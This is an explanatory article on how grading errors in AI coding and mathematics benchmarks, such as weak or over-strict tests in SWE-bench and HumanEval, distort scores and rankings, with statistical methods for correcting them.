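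The labels can also be wrong. They normally come from the official tests, so a suite that agrees with every label may miss the same bugs as those tests. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, looked for wrong programs among 20,375 submissions that AtCoder had accepted. They gave coding agents only the problem description and one correct solution, so the agents couldn't tailor tests to a particular submission or copy the official tests. OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.4, wrote tests that exposed 589 wrong programs. Tests from four other agents raised the total to 906, or 4.4% of the accepted submissions.

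The researchers discarded another 1,094 submissions that had failed only on invalid inputs. Without input validators, they would have counted more than twice as many programs as wrong, and most of those would have been false alarms.

The official tests were still slightly better at catching submissions that AtCoder had rejected. They caught 93.6% when the researchers ran them again, compared with 91.9% to 93.2% for the agents' tests. (The official figure is below 100% mainly because the researchers didn't count programs that merely ran out of time.)

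These hidden errors make recall harder to measure. A suite that caught all 906 wrong programs and accepted every other submission would have made no mistakes, but its measured recall would be only 95.6%. Some of the 4% of "correct" submissions that CodeContests++ rejects may therefore be wrong, as Shi and colleagues argue. Trying to match the labels perfectly can also remove good tests. *CodeContests-O* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly revises its test generators using feedback from labelled solutions. Xie and colleagues point out that if a test exposes a real error in a solution labelled correct, the system treats the test as faulty and changes it.

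These collections don't directly show how a suite will handle a new model's mistakes. Zhou and colleagues came closer by testing their AutoCode method on programs written by language models, 33 for each of 720 recent Codeforces problems. Its tests included an exhaustive set of small inputs, large random inputs, and inputs designed to make slow programs exceed the time limit. The tests accepted 1.3% of the programs that Codeforces had rejected and rejected 1.2% of those it had accepted.

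The same suite might be worse at catching a stronger model's mistakes. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, and the remaining ones are probably less obvious, more like those in TC-Bench's programs than those in typical wrong submissions. Benchmark maintainers could check this by having an agent search for inputs that break the new model's accepted programs, as Xie and colleagues did for human submissions.

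## Do tests taken from real software projects grade fairly?

SWE-bench and its successors grade code with tests taken from real software projects. Developers usually write such tests to check one change they have just made, whereas contest organisers write tests to judge programs they have never seen. When the benchmarks use the developers' tests to grade other versions of the same change, the tests accept many wrong solutions and reject many right ones.

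### How SWE-bench grades a fix

SWE-bench appeared in 2023, with 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects on GitHub. Each task began as an issue, which is a bug report or feature request. A developer resolved the issue with a pull request, which proposed a code change and included tests, and the project's maintainers accepted it. The benchmark gives a model the text of the issue and the code from before the change. The model must write a patch, a set of edits to that code, without seeing the tests.

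In one task, the issue reports that a SymPy function called `kernS` crashes on the expression (2x)/(x − 1). The developer who fixed it added this test:

```
assert kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)") == 2*x/(x-1)
```

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the two groups of tests that the harness runs on the patched code:

- Fail-to-pass tests, such as the one for `kernS`, fail on the original code and pass after the developer's fix. They check whether a patch resolves the issue.
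- Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the developer's fix. They check whether a patch has broken something else.

A patch has to pass every test in both groups. The developer's own fix, often called the gold patch, serves as the reference solution.

The `kernS` test is fair to correct patches because it uses the example from the issue, which any real fix will handle. But a patch that fixed only this expression, and not others like it, would also pass.

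### Wrong fixes that pass

One issue in the plotting library seaborn concerns `PolyFit`, which fits a curve to pairs of x and y values and must handle missing data. The project's test has missing values in both x and y. An IBM agent wrote a patch that removes the missing values from each list separately and raises an error if the lists then have different lengths. The patch passes the test but fails when only x has a missing value.

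In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) caught this error with tests written by GPT-4o. Their software prompts the model first for where in the project a new test belongs, and then for the test itself. It runs each new test on both the reference solution and the agents' patches, much as EvalPlus does for HumanEval, and flags any difference in the results. Two of the researchers then reviewed the flagged cases. They found inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 tasks selected for SWE-bench Verified and in 23 of the 300 easier tasks selected for SWE-bench Lite.

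Some wrong patches had also passed because of a fault in the SWE-bench harness, which reads test results from a printed log and could misread results that took up two lines. For one Django task, the list of required tests included "Regression for #9362", a comment rather than a test name. Repairing the log reader exposed 79 wrong patches in Verified and 64 in Lite, while the new tests exposed 92 in Verified and 170 in Lite. Some patches appear in both counts, so the total is 345, with 169 in Verified and 176 in Lite.

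In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 11,041 patches from the top 30 agents on the Verified leaderboard, all of which had passed the original tests. Their new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%), while UTBoost's tests rejected only 105 of the same patches.

The SWE-ABS tests come from a process with two stages:

1. GPT-5 reads the issue, the reference solution and the existing tests, and drafts new tests. It then looks for drafts that require details peculiar to the reference solution, such as the exact wording of an error message, and makes them more general. Next, the software traces which lines in the same function or class affect the edited lines or depend on them. GPT-5 writes further tests for any of those lines that the drafts don't run.
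2. GPT-5 writes altered versions of the reference solution that still pass the original tests. Three models vote on whether each version is relevant to the issue and whether it is equivalent to the reference solution. When a faulty version passes the new tests, GPT-5 writes a test to catch it. When an equivalent version fails, GPT-5 loosens the test responsible.

The first drafts did most of the work, lowering the agents' scores by an average of 10.34 percentage points. Covering the untested lines added about one point, and the second stage about three more. These are the results for the five agents that originally ranked highest:

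| Agent | Original tests | SWE-ABS tests | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.80% | 62.20% | 1 to 5 |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.40% | 65.40% | 2 to 1 |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.80% | 61.20% | 3 to 8 |
| EPAM AI/Run with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.80% | 63.80% | 4 to 3 |
| ACoder | 76.40% | 61.80% | 5 to 6 |

These figures depend on the accuracy of the new tests. Yu and colleagues inspected the tests for all 500 tasks by hand and found that their own tests for 53 tasks were too strict, because the tests required behaviour specific to the reference solution. They corrected those tests, and the results above include the corrections. They call this a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but that figure is the share of tasks with overly strict tests, not the share of correct patches that the tests rejected.

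Leaving the 53 tasks out altogether reduces the number of rejected patches from 2,184 to 1,683 (15.2% of the total) and the average fall in score from 14.56 points to 11.22. So about a tenth of the tasks produced nearly a quarter of the rejections, even after the corrections. Some of these tasks' tests may still be too strict, or the tasks may be easy to get wrong.

The researchers also classified the errors in 100 of the rejected patches. They attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes, which handled the main case but missed others. This supports the claim that most of the rejected patches were wrong, though the team was judging its own tests.

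Some cases are debatable. One Django issue involves passing a database password to another program through an environment variable, which has to contain text. The reference solution converts the password to text first. Twenty-five patches skip this step and fail a SWE-ABS test that uses a number as the password. A user with a numeric password would run into the same error, so the patches are arguably incomplete. But the issue, as the paper summarises it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, so the test is arguably too strict.

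### Right fixes that fail

In a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user points out that an option called `copy` has no effect and asks whether they are missing something. After discussing it, the developers decided to retire the option. Their test requires a warning with specific wording, including the version in which the option became obsolete and the version in which it would be removed. A patch would fail this test if it made the option work, or if it retired the option but worded the warning differently.

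OpenAI used this example in 2024 to explain why SWE-bench underestimated models. It hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of the tasks. Three people reviewed each task, and it was discarded if any of them saw a serious problem. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks in all, and 500 of the remaining ones became SWE-bench Verified.

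GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on Verified, compared with 16% on the original benchmark. Part of the increase came from Verified's larger share of easy tasks. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible tasks.

The reviewers rated whether a test would reject valid solutions, but they could report tests that were too easy to pass only in a free comment field. The "Verified" label is therefore little assurance that the tests reject wrong solutions. This may be why the SWE-ABS tests rejected at least one patch that the original tests had accepted in half of the 500 tasks.

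The screening also missed many over-strict tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and a further team checked the problems they found. The audit judged 59.4% of the 138 tasks to be flawed. The numbers of tasks here are calculated from its percentages:

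| Fault | Share of the 138 | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation ("narrow") | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests require behaviour missing from the description ("wide") | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

The task pylint-4551 has a narrow test. Pylint includes a tool that draws diagrams of Python code, and the issue is a request for the diagrams to show type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developer's fix added a function called `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the issue, but the first lines of the test file import it. If a patch solves the problem without a function of that name, Python stops with an import error before it tests the diagrams.

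Sympy-18199 has a wide test. It concerns `nthroot_mod`, a function that solves equations of the form x<sup>n</sup> = a in arithmetic that keeps only remainders after division by p. According to the issue, the function misses the solution x = 0 when p divides a. For example, 17<sup>2</sup> leaves no remainder after division by 17, so zero should be one of its fifth roots, but the function doesn't return it. The developer's pull request fixed this and two other issues, and also made the function work when p isn't prime. The tests cover all three issues, but the model is given the description of only one. OpenAI's models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two.

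OpenAI audited only tasks that its model had trouble with, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found flaws in 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16.4%. The true rate may be higher, because 362 tasks weren't audited. o3 solved those tasks consistently, so they can't be impossible, but their tests might still reject other correct solutions. If all 82 flawed tasks were impossible, the highest achievable score would be 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

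Epoch AI's estimate for SWE-bench Verified is lower, at 5% to 10% of the tasks, or 25 to 50. The 82 tasks alone exceed that range. Part of the difference may come from what counts as a flaw, because OpenAI included tasks that were extremely difficult to pass as well as impossible ones.

Models sometimes pass tests with hidden requirements. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which isn't explicitly mentioned in the issue. The model's written reasoning includes the point that Django may have added `edit_only` around version 4.1, so its training data evidently covered the project's later history. A narrow test can therefore pass a model that reproduces the original fix from its training data and fail one that works out a different fix from the issue.

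### Both errors in one benchmark

In the same February article, OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Its public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages, and the best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after a second audit estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to July 8, 2026.

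An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks, which two separate reviews then examined. In one, AI agents ran tests and inspected the code before a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task and found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

Three of the four main faults can cause false rejections: over-strict tests, descriptions that leave out requirements, and misleading descriptions. The fourth is tests that accept incomplete work because they cover too little of the requested feature. The engineers chose this as the most common fault for about 69 tasks (9.4% of the benchmark), and the agents chose it for about 30 (4.1%).

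The two kinds of error partly cancel in the total score. The best result, 80.3%, means the model passed 587 tasks, but the engineers judged only 482 tasks sound. At least 105 of the passes were therefore on tasks the engineers called broken. Some of those tasks may have had tests that were too weak, and on others the model may have guessed or remembered the hidden requirement. The engineers may also have judged too harshly.

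Even a single test can both reject correct patches and accept incorrect ones. The scikit-learn test rejects any patch that words the warning differently. But it checks only that the right warning appears when someone uses `copy`, so it would accept a patch that also showed the warning to people who don't use `copy`.

SWE-ABS found false acceptances in SWE-Bench Pro too. On 150 of its tasks, the strengthened tests lowered agents' scores by an average of 16.46 points, slightly more than on Verified. The sample included only tasks that at least one agent had passed, so the drop across the whole benchmark would probably be smaller.

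OpenAI isn't a neutral auditor, because these benchmarks score its own models and it benefits if their failures are blamed on the tests. It chose the tasks for the first audit from o3's failures, and it published the second in the week it released GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI had helped to create SWE-bench Verified and had recommended SWE-Bench Pro, so both audits exposed its own mistakes. Readers can also check the published examples. In one of them, `get_annotation` appears in the test but not in the issue.

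Independent work has found the same faults. An audit of the whole of SWE-Bench Pro, reported in the LessWrong forum discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. *What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) mainly examines SWE-Milestone, a benchmark in which many tasks build on earlier ones. Ding's software lists the names, file paths and exact texts that each test depends on, and checks whether the task description states them. In 25 of the 98 graded tasks, at least one test depended on a name or path that a model had no way to infer.

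Sections of code with such a hidden requirement failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar sections without one. When Ding removed one hidden name at a time from the reference solution, the tests no longer compiled in 126 of 128 cases. Removing the affected tests from the benchmark left its ranking largely unchanged, although scores on individual projects changed.

Ding then looked at four more benchmarks and found hidden requirements in at least a third of the tasks where the descriptions came from release notes or a language model's summary. There were almost none where people had screened the tasks or written them to fit the tests. Ding released corrected lists of tests and additions to the incomplete descriptions. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should publish such information, including its audit results, the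 hidden requirements in its tests, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks.

Another solution is to test only what a user of the software could observe. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a working program and its documentation, but not its source code. The model must write a program that behaves the same way. The tests compare the outputs of the two programs, so the model can choose its own function names and programming language. If the documentation is unclear, the model can run the original program to find out what it does. An audit of the 200 tasks found no test that used an undocumented command or option.

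This removes most hidden requirements but does not solve the problem of weak tests. The benchmark has a median of 770 tests per task, yet the tests for PHP, for example, run only about 62% of its code. The benchmark also leaves out much of software developers' work, because most developers spend their time changing existing code and have no finished version to copy.

### Would a maintainer accept the change?

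In a real project, a maintainer decides whether to accept a pull request. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared maintainers' decisions with test results. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the tests, and 47 of the developers' original fixes. They weren't told who had written each patch.

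The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of the original fixes, all of which the projects had accepted years earlier. Maintainers evidently disagree with one another, or change their standards over time. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. This adjustment reduced the average gap between the models' test scores and their lower acceptance scores from 34.9 points to 24.2. Even after the adjustment, about half of the patches that had passed the tests would not have been accepted.

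The adjustment is uncertain because the 68% comes from only 47 original fixes. Its standard error is about 7 points, which METR's error margins don't include.

The maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't fix the problem or because they broke other code, which the tests should have caught. They rejected many others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which unit tests don't try to measure, so those rejections are not false acceptances by the tests. METR cautions that the models had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would usually revise a patch after a maintainer's comments. It expects that better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

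The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. They found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue, or 3.7%. This is compatible with OpenAI's minimum of 16.4%, because with only 27 issues the true rate could be as high as 19%. The two figures also measure different things, since an over-strict test causes a false rejection only when a model submits a correct patch that doesn't meet the hidden requirement.

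Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has built a benchmark based on maintainers' standards. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, released in June with 150 tasks. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. For each one, they listed the criteria they would require a patch to meet and marked some as blockers. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

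Several kinds of grader check the criteria:

- Ordinary tests check the patch's behaviour. Where there are many valid solutions, a language model first adapts the tests to the function names and messages in the patch. A tool like this could have rescued correct patches for pylint-4551.
- The harness runs the model's own tests on the original code. They have to fail there, because a test that passes on faulty code hasn't detected the fault.
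- Other checks limit which files a patch may change and how large it may be.
- A model judge reads the patch for style and design.

Each task's writer looked for grading errors in advance by trying to get a deliberately wrong solution accepted and a correct but unusual one rejected. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement over other benchmarks, but the figure is hard to use because they describe it in one place as a lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro's and in another as fewer misclassifications of all kinds.

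Judging quality also means rejecting some programs that work. In one task, the model has to create a helper called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning in the project. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line and sent the remaining lines directly to the same output. The user would see the same text, so no test of the program's current output could detect the difference. But a later change to the helper could separate the first line from the rest, and the maintainer had made this a reason to reject the code.

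Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria. Scores fell for all eight models in its comparison with the previous version:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
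| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The tasks changed along with the criteria, so the fall in scores doesn't measure how many patches the older version had wrongly accepted. Cognition also has an interest in the results, because SWE-2 is its own model. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) opens with the model's score on FrontierCode 1.1. But SWE-2 ranked lower on the new version, falling from third to sixth among these eight models.

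The new version also relies less on the code that projects accepted. In 80% of its tasks, the reference solution differs from the original pull request, often because reviewers found mistakes in unusual cases. One of Cognition's auditing agents found a security flaw in a project's own code. SWE-bench treats the accepted change as correct, so such a mistake would become part of its reference solution.

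Many of the new criteria test for what Cognition calls thoroughness. For example, a prompt may report a bug in one part of the code when the same bug exists in another part, and the model is expected to fix both. Like the wide tests that OpenAI counted as flaws, these criteria check for something the prompt doesn't state, but a competent developer could work out the requirement from the prompt and the code. A developer could find a second copy of a bug by reading the surrounding code, but couldn't infer the name `get_annotation` that way.

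Outsiders cannot easily check whether FrontierCode's criteria stay on the right side of that line. When Cognition introduced the benchmark, it said it had no plans to publish the tasks, because models might then learn them in training. SWE-bench's tasks are public, which has let models memorise some of the fixes but has also let researchers find the flaws in the tests.

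## How far can grading errors move a score or a ranking?

Grading errors can move a score by more than ten percentage points. A grader that makes errors at the same rates for every model usually keeps the models in the right order but narrows the gaps between their scores. If its error rates differ between models, it can rank a worse model above a better one.

### From true accuracy to measured score

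Apart from luck, three numbers determine a score:

- a, the model's true accuracy
- r, the grader's recall
- f, the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, which is 1 minus the true negative rate

Right answers make up a share a of the total, and the grader accepts r of them. Wrong answers make up the remaining 1 − a, and the grader accepts f of those. The measured score is therefore

m = a·r + (1 − a)·f

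A grader that accepts 90% of correct answers (r = 0.90) and 5% of wrong ones (f = 0.05) lowers the score of a model with a true accuracy of 60% to 56%, but raises the score of a model with a true accuracy of 20% to 22%. The two kinds of error cancel when the true accuracy is f/(1 − r + f), which is one third for this grader. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a lenient judge with r = 0.9 and f = 0.3, which overrates every model with a true accuracy below 75%.

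Solving the formula for a gives the true accuracy from the measured score:

a = (m − f) / (r − f)

For the first model, that is (0.56 − 0.05)/0.85 = 0.60.

### A mathematics score

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90%, and the grader has the 86% recall that Huang and colleagues report as the average for rule-based graders. If the grader also accepts 1% of wrong answers, the measured score is

0.90 × 0.86 + 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.775

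The model loses 12.5 points, and even a perfect model would score only 86%.

The 1% figure for f is a guess, because Huang and colleagues report precision and not f. Their precision of about 99% doesn't determine f, since a strong model gives the grader few wrong answers to accept. In this example, f could be as high as 7.8% before precision fell below 99%. Even then the score would be only 78.2%, so with so few wrong answers the exact value of f hardly matters.

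### How many wrong programs do the tests accept?

For code, stronger test suites make it possible to estimate f. If the original tests never reject a right program, r is 1 and the formula becomes

f = (m − a) / (1 − a)

where m is the score on the original tests and a is the score on the stronger ones. The papers don't report f. The estimates below are simple arithmetic on the scores that Liu and colleagues published for HumanEval and Yu and colleagues published for SWE-bench Verified:

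| Model or agent | Wrong programs | Accepted by original tests | f | Share of passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 39 | 20 | 51% | 14% |
| ChatGPT | 60 | 16 | 27% | 13% |
| Phind-CodeLlama 34B | 54 | 7 | 13% | 6% |
| InCoder 6.7B | 144 | 6 | 4% | 23% |
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 189 | 83 | 44% | 21% |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 173 | 60 | 35% | 16% |

The estimates assume that the stronger tests are always correct, which makes f too high if those tests reject some right programs. If 5 of GPT-4's 20 programs were right, f would be 15/34, or 44%. Assuming that r is 1 makes f too low, because any right program that the original tests rejected is counted as wrong. This matters most for SWE-bench, where some of the original tests require details that aren't in the issue. The estimates are also imprecise because they rest on few programs. For GPT-4, the 95% interval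 runs from about 36% to 67%.

Even so, f clearly differs between models graded with the same tests. InCoder failed on most of HumanEval, including easy problems, and many of its programs were probably so wrong that almost any test would catch them. GPT-4 solved the easy problems, so its 39 wrong programs were more likely to be nearly right and to fail only on unusual inputs. A test suite therefore has no single f, because f depends on which wrong programs the suite has to catch. Factors other than model strength may also affect f. ChatGPT and Phind-CodeLlama are about equally accurate, yet ChatGPT's f is twice as high, though with so few programs that difference could be chance.

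### Two different percentages

Papers often report the share of passing programs that are wrong (1 minus precision), shown in the last column. Yu and colleagues' 19.78% is an example. This share indicates how far to trust a pass, whereas f indicates how easily a wrong program passes.

The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. InCoder has the lowest f in the table but the highest share of wrong passes. The tests accepted 4% of its wrong programs, but it wrote so many that those make up nearly a quarter of its 26 passes.

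The 30 agents in Yu and colleagues' study made 15,000 attempts, of which 11,041 passed the original tests and 8,857 also passed the new ones. The original tests therefore accepted 2,184 of the 6,143 wrong attempts, so f was 36%. Putting f into the formula lowers the agents' average score from 73.6% to 59%. Using 19.78%, the share of accepted attempts that were wrong, would incorrectly give 67%.

### When does the order change?

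If r and f are the same for models A and B, the difference between their measured scores is

m<sub>A</sub> − m<sub>B</sub> = (r − f)(a<sub>A</sub> − a<sub>B</sub>)

The gap shrinks, but the better model stays ahead as long as r is greater than f. *Benchmark Factory* (2026), a study of automatically built benchmarks for coding agents, found roughly this pattern. Switching to a judge from another model family raised scores by about 11.5 points and left the ranking unchanged. Two deliberately limited judges, one of which was given only the agent's own account of its work, also preserved the order, but their scores all fell between 0.90 and 1.00, which made agents hard to tell apart.

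Unequal error rates can reverse the order. TRAE led live-SWE-agent by 1.4 points on SWE-bench Verified's original tests but trailed it by 3.2 points on the stronger ones. If the original tests had accepted the same 35% of wrong patches from both agents, TRAE would have scored 75.3% on them, behind live-SWE-agent's 77.4%. Its lead came from the higher share of its wrong patches that passed. (The 3.2-point gap on the stronger tests is only 16 tasks, so which agent is really better remains uncertain.)

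Unequal recall has the same effect in mathematics. Suppose model A is right 90% of the time and model B 87%, and the grader accepts no wrong answers. If recall is 92% for A and 96% for B, A scores 82.8% and B scores 83.5%. Such differences in recall are plausible, since Huang and colleagues found that recall was lower for stronger models.

A much larger distortion appears in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* for PHYBench, a set of physics problems of up to olympiad difficulty. PHYBench's rule-based grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6P/18, which is the same quantity. The researchers removed 13 flawed problems out of 100 and graded the rest with a model judge:

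| Model | Original grading | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5% | 89.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 39.5% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 26.5% | 90.2% |

GPT-5.6-Sol moved from last to first, but the new order means little because the three scores are close. The more important change is that a 20-point gap disappeared. If the new judge's grades were correct, the old grader had accepted about a third of GPT-5.6-Sol's right answers and about half of Gemini's.

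The audit also slightly favoured GPT-5.6-Sol. Experts looked for flaws only in problems that this model had failed on every attempt, so flawed problems that only the other models failed stayed in the benchmark.

Grading errors don't cancel out if they all go in one direction. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) compares rules that assign a confidence to each of a model's answers. Exact text matching rejected 48 of 115 right answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. Each false rejection favoured whichever rule had less confidence in that right answer, and the false rejections were enough to reverse a comparison between rules. Looser matching reduced them to 19 but accepted 2 wrong answers. When a model judges the answers, some errors vary from run to run. Averaging several runs reduces those errors, but not the ones the judge makes every time.

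### Grading error and sampling error

Even a perfectly graded score on n problems has a standard error of √(a(1 − a)/n), because the problems are a sample. Adding problems reduces this sampling error but does not correct grading errors. In the mathematics example, 500 problems would give a 95% interval of about 74% to 81% around the measured 77.5%, which is far below the true accuracy of 90%.

Grading errors matter most near the ceiling. The table assumes 500 problems and a good grader, with a recall of 98% and no false acceptances:

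| True accuracy | Standard error from sampling | Points lost to grading | Share of marked failures that are really right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.2 | 1.0 | 2% |
| 90% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 15% |
| 99% | 0.4 | 2.0 | 66% |

As a model's accuracy approaches 100%, sampling error shrinks because its results vary less from problem to problem. False rejections increase because there are more right answers to reject. False acceptances matter less because they can add at most 1 − a, the share of answers that are wrong, to the score.

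In the physics audit, experts examined 152 cases that the original graders had marked wrong on three benchmarks drawn from public sources. They attributed 148 to the grader or the benchmark and only four to the model.

The problem can be just as large on benchmarks that still look hard. GPT-5.6-Sol had a published score of 32.3% on CritPt, a set of 70 research-level physics challenges. When the auditors graded it on 56 of them, using the same questions but their own reference answers, it scored 82.6%. Even if it had failed the other 14, it would have scored 66% overall.

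### Correcting a score

Epidemiologists have long used the formula for a to estimate how many people have a disease when the test for it is imperfect. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen gave it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). For a disease test, m is the share of people who test positive, r is the test's sensitivity, and 1 − f is its specificity.

To use the correction, researchers have to estimate r and f from an audit, a sample of answers that people have marked. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the variance of the corrected figure, which is the square of its standard error:

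[ m(1 − m)/n + a²·r(1 − r)/n<sub>right</sub> + (1 − a)²·f(1 − f)/n<sub>wrong</sub> ] / (r − f)²

Here n<sub>right</sub> and n<sub>wrong</sub> are the numbers of right and wrong answers in the audit. In the mathematics example, with 500 problems and an audit of 200 answers of each kind, the corrected score has a standard error of 3.4 points, compared with 1.9 for the uncorrected score. This increase is reasonable because the correction removes a bias of 12.5 points.

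Correcting a score using a small audit can produce an almost useless estimate. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 5.3% of a group of pregnant women tested positive for HIV. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The error was this large mainly because the study that checked the test included only 32 uninfected people.

Lee and colleagues applied the correction to model judges and worked out how to divide an audit between right and wrong answers. Under their rule, an audit of the mathematics grader should include about 13 right answers for every wrong one, because false rejections cause nearly all the uncertainty. In simulations with 1,000 test answers and 200 audited ones, their corrected 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw score almost never did.

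An audit of one model may not apply to another. Huang and colleagues measured a recall of 95% for Math-Verify on MATH problems, and Qwen3-8B scored 96.35% on MATH-500 with the same grader. With f at 1%, the corrected accuracy would be 101%, which is impossible. Chance could explain such a small excess, but the grader's recall may also be higher for this model.

Applying the same r and f to every model also can't correct a ranking, because it multiplies every gap between scores by the same factor. ChatGPT led Phind-CodeLlama by 1.9 points on HumanEval, but Phind-CodeLlama was ahead on the stronger tests. Correcting both HumanEval scores with ChatGPT's f of 27% increases ChatGPT's lead to 2.6 points.

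Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more serious case among the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Gemma 3 12B was really 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of its lead were:

| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Same r and f for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
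| Separate r and f | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge was very poor at marking Gemma's answers, with r − f of 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. The correction divides by r − f, so a small value magnifies every error in the other numbers. Using separate rates removed the wrong answer that had appeared certain, but left an interval too wide to be useful.

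In its basic form, prediction-powered inference adjusts the score by the average error in the audit rather than dividing by r − f. If a grader accepted 78 of 100 audited answers and people accepted 90, the method adds 12 points to the score. (Fiedler used a version that gives the judge less weight when it is unreliable.) Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with large samples the basic form has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction. But Lee and colleagues show that the basic form becomes biased if the share of right answers in the audit differs from the share in the benchmark. It is safest to audit a random sample of each model's answers.

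### What to report

Other researchers can interpret a score, and reproduce it, only if they know how the grader worked. A report should include:

- the full prompt, with any instructions on answer format
- the extraction rule, and the treatment of empty, cut-off and timed-out responses
- the grader's version and settings or, for a model judge, the exact model and its instructions
- the version of the problems, reference answers and test suite
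- the results of an audit of accepted and rejected answers for each model

*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* recommends most of the first three. It also recommends grading every model in a comparison the same way, which is necessary but doesn't guarantee the similar error rates that a fair comparison needs. Of the answers Math-Verify marked correct, the paper's simplest grader accepted about 19% for Qwen3-8B before training and 91% afterwards.

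For a model judge, Fiedler also asks researchers to estimate r and f with confidence intervals and to state whether the published score is raw or corrected. Researchers should weaken their claims when r − f is small or differs between models. *Benchmark Factory* treats the judge as a fixed part of the benchmark, so any pass mark has to be set again if the judge changes.

The audit can be small. In the mathematics example, a person who checked 100 rejected answers would find about 56 correct. Since the grader rejected 22.5% of all answers, correcting for these errors adds about 12.6 points to the score, with a standard error of 1.1 points from the audit. Checking every rejection is practical when a model scores near the ceiling, because a score of 97% on 500 problems leaves only 15 rejected answers.

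Accepted answers need checking too, because an audit of rejections alone can only raise a score. If a person checks 100 accepted answers and finds no mistakes, up to about 3% of all accepted answers could still be wrong, at 95% confidence. In the mathematics example, that could lower the corrected score by up to 2.3 points.
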